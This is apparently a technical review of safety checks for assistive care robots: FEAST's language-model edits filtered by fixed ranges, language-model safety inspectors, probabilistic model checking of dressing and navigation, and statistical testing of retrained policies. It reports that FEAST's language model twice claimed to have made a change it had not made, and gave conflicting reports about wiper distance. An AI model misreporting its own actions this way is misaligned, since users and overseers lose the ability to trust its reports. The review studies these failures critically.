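3. Ordinary software then checks safety. An edit may add only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retraction of the arm, and a retraction may start only from positions that the team has tested. An edit may change a setting only to a value inside a preset range.
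4. Edits that pass take effect, and the software reports the others as failures.
5. A language model writes a short summary of the result for the user.

One request can produce several edits, and some may pass while others fail. When the participant with multiple sclerosis asked the arm to feed her as fast as it could, the software sped up the mug and the wiper but not the fork. She asked how to speed up the fork, and the software named the relevant setting. Her next request, for high speed "when feeding with a utensil", worked.

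Padmanabha and colleagues kept a language model within narrow limits before FEAST did. They let the model choose among fixed movements of the Obi arm but never set the arm's joint angles. They considered having a person inspect the generated code, as other researchers had suggested, but rejected this because a feeding arm has to respond immediately.

### What FEAST could and could not change

Jenamani and colleagues collected 46 types of request from interviews with 21 care recipients. They judged that FEAST could meet 36 of them, the University of Washington's feeding robot could meet 17, and FLAIR, an earlier system whose methods for picking up food are reused in FEAST, could meet 15.

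These figures measure the range of features more than the quality of the checks. The list includes drinking, mouth wiping and a mount that fits different furniture, and neither of the older systems offers drinking or wiping. The designers also scored their own system. The Washington robot lets its user edit fixed arm positions, and one man used this feature to give it a risky resting position. FEAST lacks the feature. Only the experimenters can edit such positions, which gives users less freedom but avoids that hazard.

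During the six home meals, the two care recipients asked for 29 changes. The software rejected two and applied only part of six others, in several cases because the language model used a setting or command that the software did not recognise. At least four other changes passed every check but did not do what the person meant.

Most of these mistakes came from the request to end each sip with a button, which the software kept applying to every tool. The participant needed five requests and two questions to get the arrangement she wanted. In another meal, the man with the spinal cord injury asked the software to stop showing the confirmation pages. The software received "Top show continue confirmation pages", presumably a mishearing of "Stop", and turned the pages on. This did no harm, and his next request fixed it, but the check would also have accepted a mishearing that removed a confirmation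 somebody relied on.

Both participants rated the system highly for adaptability and safety, and said it gave them more control over their meals than their professional carers did. They were less satisfied with its explanations, partly because they could ask it questions from only one page of the interface.

An occupational therapist who had not helped to develop FEAST invented ten situations and adapted the robot to each. The therapist made 13 requests for changes, rated their success at 5 out of 5, and preferred the adapted robot in all ten situations.

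In one trial, the therapist asked the robot to hold the mouth wiper three centimetres from the face. The software rejected the request because the distance was outside the safety limits, and gave 15 centimetres as the closest the wiper could come. At the first home meal, however, it had reported bringing the wiper to seven centimetres. The limits may have differed between the trials, or one of the software's answers may have been wrong, and a user could not tell which.

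In the second, the therapist wanted the robot to bring each bite without waiting for an open mouth. Twice the software reported that it had made the change, but it had confused the open-mouth signal with a confirmation page. The therapist discovered this only by asking another question. A third request removed the signal, and the safety check allowed it. That might suit someone who finds the signal tiring, but the interviewee with the tracheostomy would lose a chance to finish swallowing before more food arrived.

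### When a language model does the checking

FEAST uses a language model to write edits and ordinary software to approve them. Several systems from 2026 also use a language model for part of the approval.

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to watch videos of a mobile robot preparing a meal and say what they would change. Giving this feedback took about six minutes on average. When asked instead to compare pairs of robot settings, participants completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons within a 30-minute limit.

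A language model interpreted each person's comments in terms that occupational therapists use, then turned them into decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a setting. Each person's set had three trees, one each for speed, distance from the person and frequency of notifications. The system produced ten versions of each set of trees, and a second language model from a different company scored them.

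The second model checked only the structure of the trees. Each question had to test one thing and have separate "yes" and "no" branches, and every branch had to end in a permitted value. Its instructions were to ignore clinical logic, so a tree that made the robot move fastest whenever it came close to the person could get a perfect score. If none of the ten versions got a perfect score, the system stopped and requested human review.

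To test this judge, Shankar and colleagues made 360 faulty versions of good trees. The judge's scores were right 96.94 per cent of the time, which is impressive, but an ordinary program could check the last two criteria without error. The first is harder to check because the questions are in everyday English, which is partly why the researchers chose a language model.

Two experts checked the trees against all 42 inferred preferences and found that every one had been preserved. Three therapists then reviewed the final trees and rated them highly for avoiding physical and practical risks. But no robot had yet run the trees, and the task deliberately left out feeding and handing objects to the person.

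*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Safety Inspector", a language model that can interpret images. It uses a picture of a table to check whether a robot's plan is safe. It might reject a plan to move a roll of tape past a pair of scissors, for example. The robot may act only on a plan that passes, and after three failures the system calls for human help.

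Three versions of the Inspector decided correctly in 90.0 to 97.7 per cent of 390 test cases from unseen scenes, so even the best made about nine mistakes. These overall figures do not separate approvals of dangerous plans from rejections of safe ones, although the two mistakes have very different consequences for a care recipient.

Results were worse in a second experiment, where only 16 of 50 scenes ended with a plan that the Inspector passed and human reviewers confirmed as safe and complete. The other 34 scenes did not necessarily produce dangerous plans, since a plan could also fail by being incomplete or never passing the Inspector. The Inspector also began this experiment without any training on these scenes, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, the system as a whole was not reliable, even though individual decisions were accurate.

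The Inspector also learns from its own corrections after another language model approves them. The check can therefore change after deployment, and it might later pass a plan that it once rejected. Wu and colleagues say they have not tested whether this learning stays stable over long periods, and that their method does not replace formal verification.

A language model's judgement is a less predictable check than FEAST's range limits. A range check always gives the same answer for the same value, and anyone can read the range to see what it will refuse. A language model's answer may depend on the wording of the request or on details in a picture, and the main evidence for its reliability is a success rate on test cases. That rate may not hold for a care recipient whose requests and circumstances are unlike those in the tests.

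Vogelgesang, Soltani and colleagues (2026), in *StretchBot*, reached a similar view while building a robot that coaches people through stretching exercises. They used a language model to check the format, tone and coherence of the robot's responses before the robot acted, but they recommend fixed rules for limits on motion, forbidden actions and emergency stops. Their trial had only three participants, so this recommendation is best read as engineering judgement.

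Even so, a language model can detect dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a request for faster feeding from someone with a tracheostomy. It is safest to let the model block changes but never override a fixed limit, so that the robot accepts a change only if the fixed rules allow it and the model approves it. The model's mistakes can then block a useful change but cannot let through one that the rules forbid. Blocking a change can also do harm, for example if the model rejects a request to slow down an arm that is feeding someone too fast, so the person needs a quick way to appeal to a human.

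### Safe ranges and unsafe combinations

Jenamani and colleagues write that FEAST's ranges are "carefully chosen to ensure that safety is guaranteed". This claim is too strong. If the checking software works, it guarantees that every accepted setting is within its range and every added step is of a permitted kind. This ensures the person's safety only if every combination of permitted settings and steps is safe for that person with the tool being used. The evidence for that is the designers' own testing and judgement.

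The ranges did not fully suit the participant even at the first home meal, when the minimum distance proved too cautious. A limit can also be too loose for someone else, or become too loose as a disease progresses, and the software would still accept the same values.

Combinations of settings are a deeper problem, because the check tests each setting separately. If a behaviour tree has settings x₁, …, xₖ with permitted ranges D₁, …, Dₖ, a series of requests can produce any combination in D₁ × … × Dₖ. With waits counted in whole seconds, FEAST's settings for picking up a bite allow 3 speeds × 96 waits × 2 confirmation choices = 576 combinations. During the first home meal, the participant asked for top speed, the closest possible distance and no confirmation screens, and the software granted most of this.

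Take again a person who needs 40 seconds between mouthfuls. If w is the waiting time and f the time the arm takes to fetch food, the safe settings are those with

w + f ≥ 40

The person needs at least 40 seconds for each bite, so the wait (w) and the time the arm takes to fetch food (f) must add up to at least 40 seconds. Separate limits on w and f can't express this exactly. If the fastest arm fetches food in 15 seconds, the designers could make every combination safe by setting the minimum wait to 25 seconds at every speed. But with a slow arm that takes 30 seconds, the person would then wait at least 55 seconds for each bite, 15 more than they need. Checking the sum directly would be better, but somebody has to know how long this person needs and write it down.

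Model checking could help with rules of this kind. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that turns any behaviour tree into a formal model. A model checker can test this model before use, and the robot can also run it directly. An engineer could use the checker to find out whether any sequence of steps brings a second bite too soon or moves the fork towards the face without a signal. The result would still depend on the 40-second figure and on how well the model describes the arm.

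The permitted steps can also cause problems. Jenamani and colleagues limit where a retraction may start, but describe no similar limit for a pause or a wait for a gesture. If someone added a wait while the fork was in the mouth, the arm would stay there until the person made the gesture. That could be hard with a fork in the mouth, especially for someone who had forgotten which gesture the robot was waiting for.

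### A new gesture is new code

FEAST also lets users create their own gestures, and its check is weakest for these. The user names and describes a gesture, then records three to five examples of it and three to five of other movements. A language model writes a short program to distinguish the gesture from the other movements, using measurements of the head and face. The software also adjusts the program's thresholds, such as how far the head must turn, to best fit the recordings.

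If the program crashes or misclassifies an example, the language model tries again, up to three times. After that, the software keeps the best program, even if it still makes mistakes. The user can then choose the gesture as the signal for the arm to approach.

The man with the spinal cord injury created two gestures at home, a long open mouth and a still head. Both programs scored 83.33 per cent on his recordings. With three to five examples of each kind, that score is possible only if there were six recordings and each program got one wrong. The score does not show which kind of mistake was made. If a program missed a real gesture, he would have to repeat it, but if it detected one he had not made, the arm could approach while he was talking or coughing.

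Jenamani and colleagues also tested the method on eight gestures made by three people without disabilities, whom they strapped into a wheelchair to imitate limited movement. Programs with personalised thresholds achieved an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for programs without them. F1 combines the share of real gestures a program detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. These scores come from the example recordings, and the software had tuned the programs to recordings of that kind, so the programs could perform worse during a real meal.

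To address these concerns, the designers made the interface show the user the program's score and let the user try out the gesture with the arm near the face but no utensil in its grip. The program runs in a separate, memory-limited part of the computer, so a fault in it is less likely to disrupt the rest of the software. A false detection can only start one of the arm's existing approach movements, and the collision monitoring, head-position limits and emergency stops remain active.

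These precautions make a violent collision much less likely. They are less effective against a gentle approach at the wrong moment, because the arm's motion would look normal. Trying out a gesture for a minute in a quiet room is also a poor test of how it will work over a long dinner with friends. A better test would be to record the person talking, laughing, chewing and coughing, and to reject any program that detects the signal in these recordings.

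More broadly, the designers argue that users can question the robot and correct its mistakes, as both participants did at home. Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's explanations also come from a language model and may be wrong. The therapist noticed the false reports about the open-mouth signal and had the time and ability to type another question. Someone with food in their mouth and the robot's arm approaching may not have the time or ability to do that.

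## Calculating the probability of harm before a changed plan is run

Checking a robot's program against rules can show that the robot never takes a forbidden step. This is less useful for a hazard like a snagged sleeve, because cloth sometimes catches however carefully the program is written. For such a hazard, the people responsible need to know how often it will lead to harm, and whether a proposed change would make harm too likely.

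*Probabilistic model checking* uses a mathematical model of the task to calculate the probability of an outcome such as harm, so the answer can be ready before the robot moves. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes 25 years of uses, including airbags, heart pacemakers and mobile robots that worked in offices and care homes. Those robots repeated the calculation as the map of their surroundings changed.

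### Dressing as a chain of states

The simplest model of this kind is a *discrete-time Markov chain*. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, and a probability for each possible step from one state to another. The probabilities of the steps out of a state add up to 1. The next step depends only on the present state, not on how the robot reached it.

In this example, a robot pulls a sleeve onto a care recipient's arm, and each attempt snags with probability s. The other figures are illustrative.

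| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Dressed | 1 − s |
| Attempt | Snag | s |
| Snag | Attempt (the robot frees the cloth and tries again) | 0.8 |
| Snag | Human takes over | 0.19 |
| Snag | Harmful pull | 0.01 |

The task ends when the person is dressed, a human takes over or the robot pulls harmfully. Let h be the probability that a dressing that starts with an attempt ends in a harmful pull. The robot has to hit a snag first. After that, it either does harm at once or frees the cloth and starts again, with the same danger as before:

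h = s(0.01 + 0.8h)

Solving for h gives

h = 0.01s / (1 − 0.8s)

If one attempt in ten snags, h is about 0.0011, or one harmful pull in 920 dressings.

### What one can ask of the model

Engineers write their questions in *probabilistic computation tree logic*, or PCTL, which adds probabilities to temporal logic. They write P=? [F harm] to ask for the probability of ever reaching the state "harm", where F means "eventually". The requirement P≤0.002 [F harm] is true if that probability is at most 0.002. Engineers can also include a deadline, as in P≥0.95 [F≤3 dressed], which means that the person must be dressed within three steps at least 95 per cent of the time. The three-step limit allows for one snag.

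The model can also record a quantity for each state, such as the seconds or battery charge used, and calculate the average total. The benefits of a change can then be compared with its risks.

A five-state chain can be solved by hand. For larger chains, a program such as PRISM, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues develop, sets up an equation like the one above for every state and solves the equations together, often by successive approximation. In the dressing example, the probability of harm is 0.001 on the first attempt, 0.00108 within two attempts and 0.001086 within three, and it approaches 0.001087 as the number of attempts increases.

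Model size limits probabilistic model checking, although the limit is high. One analysis of the Bluetooth protocol used models with more than ten billion states. But the computation grows faster when the software also has to choose the best plan among many. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) reports that full probabilistic model checking failed on larger planning problems. Its method has an ordinary planner draft the plan first and adds the uncertainties afterwards.

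### Refusing a faster motion

A carer in a hurry asks the robot to pull the sleeve faster, and the faster motion snags twice as often.

| | Usual motion (s = 0.10) | Faster motion (s = 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot finishes the sleeve | 0.978 | 0.952 |
| Human takes over | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Harmful pull | 0.0011 | 0.0024 |
| Average number of attempts | 1.09 | 1.19 |

If the limit is 0.002, the usual motion passes and the software refuses the faster one before the robot has tried it. The faster motion slightly more than doubles the probability of harm, because extra snags also lead to extra attempts. If an attempt takes 60 seconds at the usual speed and 40 at the higher one, the average time spent on attempts falls from 65 seconds to 48, which would save the carer 17 seconds per sleeve.

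The limit corresponds to a snag probability of about 0.172. The maker can calculate this threshold once, and the check before a plan is run then only has to compare the plan's snag probability with it.

If the robot called for help at the first snag instead of trying again, the refused faster motion would have a harm probability of exactly 0.002, just low enough to pass. But a person would then have to help with about one dressing in five, which might be fine for a user whose daughter is in the next room but useless for one who lives alone.

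The limit on the probability of harm is a judgement that PRISM cannot provide, because it depends on how serious the harm is. At one dressing a day, a probability of 0.002 means a harmful pull roughly every 16 months. That is far too often if the pull dislocates a shoulder, but perhaps tolerable if it causes a minute's soreness.

### A dressing model that updates itself

Rafiq and colleagues' 2025 framework applies this method to a robot that puts a jacket on someone. Its ten-state chain covers the robot's responses to a snag, described earlier, and the chance that a snag gets worse unnoticed. The chain also limits how long the robot keeps trying to free the cloth itself. Its probabilities are symbols, which the framework replaces with numbers while the robot works.

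Two programs, PRISM and PARAM, solve the chain in advance and produce a formula for each requirement, much like the formula for h above. The robot then only has to put in current numbers. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) explain in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* that this helps because the programs do the demanding algebra once, without time pressure, and the result can be reused whenever new data arrive.

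The numbers come from the robot's sensors and from what the wearer tells it. The framework combines them with an initial estimate by *Bayesian updating*, which gives each source a weight according to how much evidence stands behind it:

p = [c₀ / (c₀ + k)] · p₀ + [k / (c₀ + k)] · x

Here p₀ is the initial estimate, c₀ is the number of observations that estimate counts as, k is the number of observations since, and x is the share of those in which the event happened. If the initial snag probability is 0.10 and counts as 50 observations, and 15 of the next 50 attempts snag, the new estimate is 0.20. Recent observations count for more in x than old ones, so the estimate can adjust as a person's movement changes.

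If the calculated risk crosses a threshold, the robot yields to touch, slows down or aborts. This check runs during dressing, but the same formulas could be used beforehand to calculate the risk of a changed motion from its expected values instead of current ones.

The evidence so far is thin. Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the framework by putting ranges of values into the formulas and drawing heat maps of the results, with no robot or wearer involved. They had tested the lower-level reactions to snags and complaints of pain separately, in physical trials with simulated snags. The heat maps suggest that reliable human help can make up for a robot that is bad at freeing cloth, and that a robot that is good at it can make up for unreliable help. This is plausible, but it follows largely from the model's assumption that either the robot or a person can resolve a snag. The researchers also labelled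 a probability of undetected escalation below 0.5 as "safe". That limit is far too high for use in someone's bedroom, so the thresholds are best read as placeholders.

One of the published formulas also needs correcting before anyone uses it. For undetected escalation, the paper prints

P = (100·p₃·p₂ + 98·p₂ − 99) / (88·p₂ − 100)

where p₂ is the probability of detecting a potential snag and p₃ is the probability that the robot keeps monitoring without acting. The text treats a high p₃ as dangerous, as one would expect. But with p₂ at 0.5, raising p₃ from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the result from 0.71 to 0.18. This may be only a misprint. A robot that used the formula as printed, however, would calculate a lower risk the more snags it ignored, and it would do so very quickly.

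This model restarts after every outcome. Taken literally, "the dressing eventually succeeds" is therefore true of a robot that aborts nine times and succeeds on the tenth attempt, and "the robot eventually aborts" is practically certain. The requirements on success and aborting make sense only if the calculation stops at the end of one dressing, as it does in the five-state example.

### Choosing a route through the home

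Researchers at the University of York have used the same kind of calculation to choose where a care robot drives. *Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated robot that patrols a home to check on a frail resident. The map has 30 locations joined by straight stretches. Each stretch has a length and a risk level, which gives the probability that the robot gets across, the probability that it stays where it is for the moment, and the probability that it fails in a way that ends the mission.

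The software finds the shortest route and the route that seems most likely to succeed. It then builds a model of each and uses PRISM to calculate the probability that the robot will arrive. The robot takes the route with the higher probability.

The robot's chance of arriving depends on whether it can try again after being held up. For example, suppose it crosses a stretch with probability 0.95, has to wait with probability 0.04 and fails permanently with probability 0.01. Its chance of crossing five such stretches without waiting is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or about 77 per cent. If it can retry after each wait, its chance of arriving is about 95 per cent.

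The risks change from minute to minute as people move around. The software assumes that the resident will take the shortest path to their destination, and it raises its estimate of the risk on any stretch that the robot would share with them. In one example, this cut the estimated probability that the robot's route would succeed from 97 per cent to 40 per cent. The software then found another route with a probability of about 96 per cent.

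Hamilton and colleagues ran 25,000 simulated missions at each of eleven levels of human unpredictability. The robot completed 99.8 per cent of missions when the resident moved exactly as predicted and 88.5 per cent when the resident was completely unpredictable. These figures measure how often the robot finished its round, so they are not evidence of how often it would injure someone. For instance, a mission counted as a failure if the robot stood still for ten steps in a row, which would not hurt the resident.

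Much of the robot's success also came from asking the resident to move. Even with perfectly predictable movement, the robot made about 45 such requests per 100 missions, and the simulated resident always complied. The simulated resident represented someone with mild impairments, and many care recipients could not do as the robot asked.

Stefanakos (2026) reports in *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* that the project's software now plans whole missions, such as collecting ingredients from several places and bringing them to someone who is cooking. It still checks candidate plans before the robot carries them out. The team tested it on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a home-like setting. If it finds no route that is safe enough, the robot looks for another, asks the person to move, or waits and plans again.

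Stefanakos adds that predicting where people will go mainly helps avoid delays, and that onboard sensors prevent collisions when the prediction is wrong. Relying on sensors to prevent collisions is sensible because the prediction of a person's next move is the least reliable part of the model.

This kind of check can cover an adaptation before the robot sets off, such as when a carer adds a stop to its daily round or marks a hallway as cluttered after buying a wheelchair. Steering round someone in the hall, by contrast, is a momentary reaction.

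### The proof is about the model

As with other model checking, PRISM's results hold only for the model, which is the main objection to this approach. Gerasimou and Zhao warn that inaccurate or outdated probabilities give misleading results and lead to bad decisions about adaptation.

In the dressing example, a fairly small error in the snag probability is enough to make the software accept a change it should refuse. A carer proposes a slightly faster motion that makes snags 50 per cent more likely. The robot's records give a snag probability of 0.10 for the usual motion, so the software calculates 0.15 for the faster one and a probability of harm of 0.0017, and accepts the change. But the records date from the spring, and the wearer's elbow has stiffened since then. The true snag probability is now 0.14 for the usual motion and 0.21 for the faster one. This raises the probability of harm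 to 0.0025, at which the software should have refused the change.

Overestimating the probability of harm can block a change that would have been safe. If the records were made while the person had a sore shoulder that has since healed, the robot may keep dressing them more slowly than it needs to.

Updating the estimate helps, but it takes time. Suppose a minor stroke raises the probability of a snag from 0.10 to 0.20, and the robot's old estimate is worth 50 observations. By the updating formula, the estimate will need about 130 further attempts on average to pass 0.172, the point at which the motion breaks the limit. At one dressing a day, that is just over four months. If the old estimate were worth only ten observations, 26 attempts would be enough. But three or more snags in the first ten attempts would then rule out the motion, and there is about a 7 per cent chance of that even if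 the true rate is still 0.10. A carer who reports the stroke on the day it happens is a better safeguard than either setting.

Harmful pulls are harder to learn about than snags. At the usual speed, this robot would hit about 40 snags a year, and one in a hundred of them would do harm. If the true share were two in a hundred, the probability of harm would be 0.0022, which is over the limit even for the usual motion. One household could take years to collect enough evidence to tell these two shares apart.

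A more basic difficulty with checking any plan before it runs is that the robot has never used the faster motion on this person, so the claim that it doubles snagging has to come from somewhere else, such as a mannequin, a simulator or other people's arms. The calculation above also keeps the 0.01 fixed, but a faster pull may make each snag more harmful, which would change the 0.01 as well as s.

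Gerasimou and Zhao's method can help with the initial estimates. Experts often cannot estimate the probability of a single step in a model, but they may know how the whole task usually turns out. In one of their examples, a fruit-picking robot can reposition itself and try again after a failed grasp, much as the dressing robot does after a snag. The method infers the probabilities of the separate steps from the success rate and average duration of 200 past missions.

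A carer could supply the same sort of knowledge. She is unlikely to know how often an attempt snags, but she may remember being called to help about nine times in 200 dressings. The probability that a human takes over is 0.19s / (1 − 0.8s), and setting this equal to 9/200, or 0.045, gives a snag probability s of about 0.20. The accuracy of this estimate depends on her memory and the other figures in the chain. Gerasimou and Zhao tested their method on the fruit-picking robot and a currency-trading service, so its value in care is still uncertain.

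### Using the pessimistic end of the estimate

An engineer can calculate with a range instead of a single figure and judge the change by the worse end. If 15 of 100 test attempts with a new motion snagged, the best single estimate of the snag rate is 0.15, and the motion passes. But at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the same test is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.22. At that rate the probability of harm is 0.0027, so the motion fails a cautious check. If 150 of 1,000 attempts had snagged, the upper figure would be about 0.17 and the motion would just pass.

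Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, built a framework that learns a range for each uncertain rate and produces a range for each result. They applied it to a mission in which an underwater robot inspects and repairs offshore equipment. They object to single estimates partly because a small error in a model's inputs can become a larger error in its results. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) similarly reports that warning systems learned as robust Markov models were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives in its experiments.

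For rare disasters, Zhao and colleagues' method needs little information from experts. An engineer might say only that she is 90 per cent sure that harmful pulls happen no more than once in 1,000 hours of dressing. After 100 hours without a harmful pull, their formula puts the upper end of the estimated rate at no more than about 1.45 per 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours without one, that limit falls to about 1.11. A robot that dresses someone for ten minutes a day would take more than 16 years to reach 1,000 hours, so the data would have to come from many households.

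The upper end also can never fall below one in 1,000 hours, however long the robot's clean record, because the engineer's statement leaves open that the true rate is exactly that. To justify a lower figure, she would have to make a stronger claim at the start. This pessimistic approach assumes no more than she knows, but the result still depends on her being right.

Ranges also widen quickly when several figures are uncertain. If s lies between 0.08 and 0.22, and the share of snags that do harm lies between 0.003 and 0.02, the probability of harm could be anything from 0.0003 to about twenty times that, 0.0053. A robot that always acted on the highest figure would refuse nearly every change, including the slower motion that someone with a stiffening arm may need. For a change like that, it would be fairer to calculate the pessimistic figure for the old motion too and use the motion with the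 lower one.

A range cannot account for something that is missing from the model. The five-state chain gives the robot the same 80 per cent chance of freeing the cloth on the fourth try as on the first, although by then the wearer's arm is tired and may be sinking. An engineer who knew this could add separate states for later attempts. Other omissions are harder to foresee. The chain has no state for a wearer who loses her balance while reaching for the other sleeve, so PRISM would calculate a zero probability of that fall at any speed.

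## Testing a robot policy whose neural network has been retrained

Suppose a manufacturer retrains its robotic feeding arm on recordings of people who can barely open their mouths, then sends the new version to arms already in people's homes. An engineer can list every weight that changed in the neural network, but can't tell from the list whether the fork will now come too fast at someone who is coughing. No single weight represents speed or distance, so the engineer can't check individual weights against a safe range. A probability model doesn't help either without a figure for how often the new motion goes wrong.

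Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) discuss this problem in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, using a robot that must not harm people. The person using a learning algorithm typically does not know which networks would make the robot hurt someone, so they cannot exclude those networks in advance. Penalising harm during training is not enough, because training on limited data can still produce a harmful network. The same researchers' plain-language page for the University of Massachusetts, *AI Safety*, points out that people can usually recognise bad behaviour in a log without knowing its cause. Evidence about a retrained policy therefore has to come from behaviour, whether in trials of the new policy, records of the old one, or simulation.

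### How many trials are enough

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the maker needs a clean record so long that a robot failing at rate p would produce it at most 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a retrained policy fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure. If each trial is one mouthful fed by the robot, a person who eats 30 mouthfuls at each of three daily meals would need about 33 days to complete them.

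| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Days at 90 mouthfuls a day | Time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 33 | 11 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 333 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 3,329 (9 years) | 3 years |

To show that failures are rarer than a given rate, a maker needs a failure-free record about three times as long as the average interval between failures at that rate. A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure. A maker that wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,740 trials, and has to decide on that number before starting.

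Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how much harm the failure does. Dropping a pea every 11 days hardly matters, but jabbing a fork into someone's gum that often would be intolerable.

An arm that makes one approach every 20 seconds could complete 2,995 approaches to a mannequin in about 17 hours, so the maker could run such a test before anyone eats from the retrained arm. But the test covers only hazards that a mannequin can reproduce, because a mannequin does not cough, flinch or turn to answer a question.

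Most robot tests use few trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the feasible number at about 10 to 60 per setting, because somebody has to reset the scene each time. Fifty trials without a failure are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 5.8 per cent. For a feeding robot, that would be about five failed mouthfuls a day.

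### Comparing the new policy with the old

A maker may also want to know whether the new policy is better than the one it would replace. Finding out can take far fewer trials if the difference is large.

Ordinary statistical tests are unreliable if testers compare the original and retrained policies after each pair of trials and stop when one is clearly ahead. Each comparison is another chance that one policy will look clearly better by luck, so the real error rate rises above the stated 5 per cent.

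Snyder and colleagues developed a test, STEP, that accounts for repeated checks of the results. The evaluator first chooses an acceptable chance of a wrong verdict and a maximum number of trials. STEP spreads that chance evenly over the permitted trials, then calculates how lopsided the running score must be at each point to justify stopping.

| Comparison | Success rates over all trials | Trials of each before STEP decided |
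|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: an early and a later version of one network | 56% and 92% (50 trials each) | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill: one network with an unfamiliar and a familiar mug and towel | 28% and 80% (50 trials each) | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: two different networks | 68% and 76% (100 trials each) | Undecided |
| Stacking cubes in simulation: two different networks | 0% and 3% (500 trials each) | 225 |

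The towel test is the closest to testing a retrained care robot, because both versions came from the same training run. The spill test suggests a risk in households, where somebody may buy a new mug without realising that it could affect the robot.

Modest differences are hard to detect, as the carrot test shows. If the true success rates were 68 and 76 per cent, the evaluator would need to allow for about 500 trials of each policy. For a feeding arm, a gap of eight percentage points means about seven more failed mouthfuls a day. A maker that ran 100 trials of each version and reported "no significant difference" could easily miss a decline of that size, so an undecided test is not evidence that the new version is as good as the old.

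Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended this approach to graded scores, such as partial credit for picking up an object but failing to place it. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials it becomes

X × [1 + ξ(new score − old score)]

Scores run from 0 to 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, determines how strongly each result affects X. Once X reaches 20, the evaluator can conclude that the new policy is better, with at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so wrongly. If ξ stays at 0.5, X grows by half each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, so eight such results in a row are enough.

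This method is little help with rare harm, because X in the formula does not change when both policies succeed. Suppose the old policy fails once in 1,000 mouthfuls and the new one never fails. With ξ at 0.5, the evaluator would need about 8,000 pairs of trials to collect eight informative ones.

A maker that compares several trained candidates is more likely to make an error, because each comparison could be wrong. Five policies make ten pairs, and splitting a 5 per cent error limit equally leaves 0.5 per cent for each pair. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) at first gives more of the limit to pairs that should be easy to separate. Once a pair is decided, its share passes to the remaining pairs. This method needed up to 50 per cent fewer trials on real robots than other statistically rigorous methods.

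### Near misses and severity

Giving partial credit provides more information per trial than recording only success or failure. Across five simulated tasks, N-SCORE needed 598 runs in total with partial credit, compared with 1,280 for STEP using only success or failure and 2,000 for a fixed plan. On a real robot, the totals were 286, 376 and 500 respectively. In an apple-cutting task, 29 trials of each policy were enough to tell them apart with partial credit, while 50 were not enough using only success or failure.

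These scores measured progress on a task rather than harm, but a maker could score danger in a similar way. For a feeding arm, the maker could record the peak force, how close the arm came to the eyes and the time since the last swallow. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the fork touching the lip with more than 1 newton, the limit Nanavati set for the approach to the face.

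Near misses are more common than injuries, so testing for them takes fewer trials. Suppose one such contact in 20 hurts the person. Keeping painful contacts below 1 in 1,000 mouthfuls then means keeping near misses below 1 in 50, and 149 trials without a near miss would show that. But this number of trials depends on the figure of one in 20. If retraining makes the arm faster, each contact may be more likely to hurt, and the old ratio would make the new policy look safer than it is.

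An average score can also hide severe events. Suppose the old policy scores 0.90 for gentleness on every mouthful. The new one scores 0.95 on 99 mouthfuls out of 100, but jabs the person on the remaining one and scores 0. Its average is 0.94, so with enough trials N-SCORE would correctly show that it is gentler on average, even though it would jab the person almost every day.

The maker can set a separate limit for each serious harm and use the graded score only to choose among policies that meet those limits. This is better than giving a jab much more weight in the score, because then all ordinary mouthfuls would score nearly the same and the test would again depend on rare events.

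### Keeping the old policy unless the new one passes

Thomas and colleagues built that kind of limit into the learning procedure itself. They call their algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Earlier work on the same idea used the name *high-confidence policy improvement*. For a robot, the procedure works like this:

1. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, so that a policy is acceptable if g is zero or less. The user also chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance that the procedure will return an unacceptable policy.
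2. The software splits the available data into two parts.
3. Using only the first part, it selects one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test.
4. Using only the second part, it calculates a cautious upper estimate of g for that candidate.
5. If this estimate is zero or less, the software returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the robot keeps the old policy.

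Written as a formula, the guarantee is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from them.

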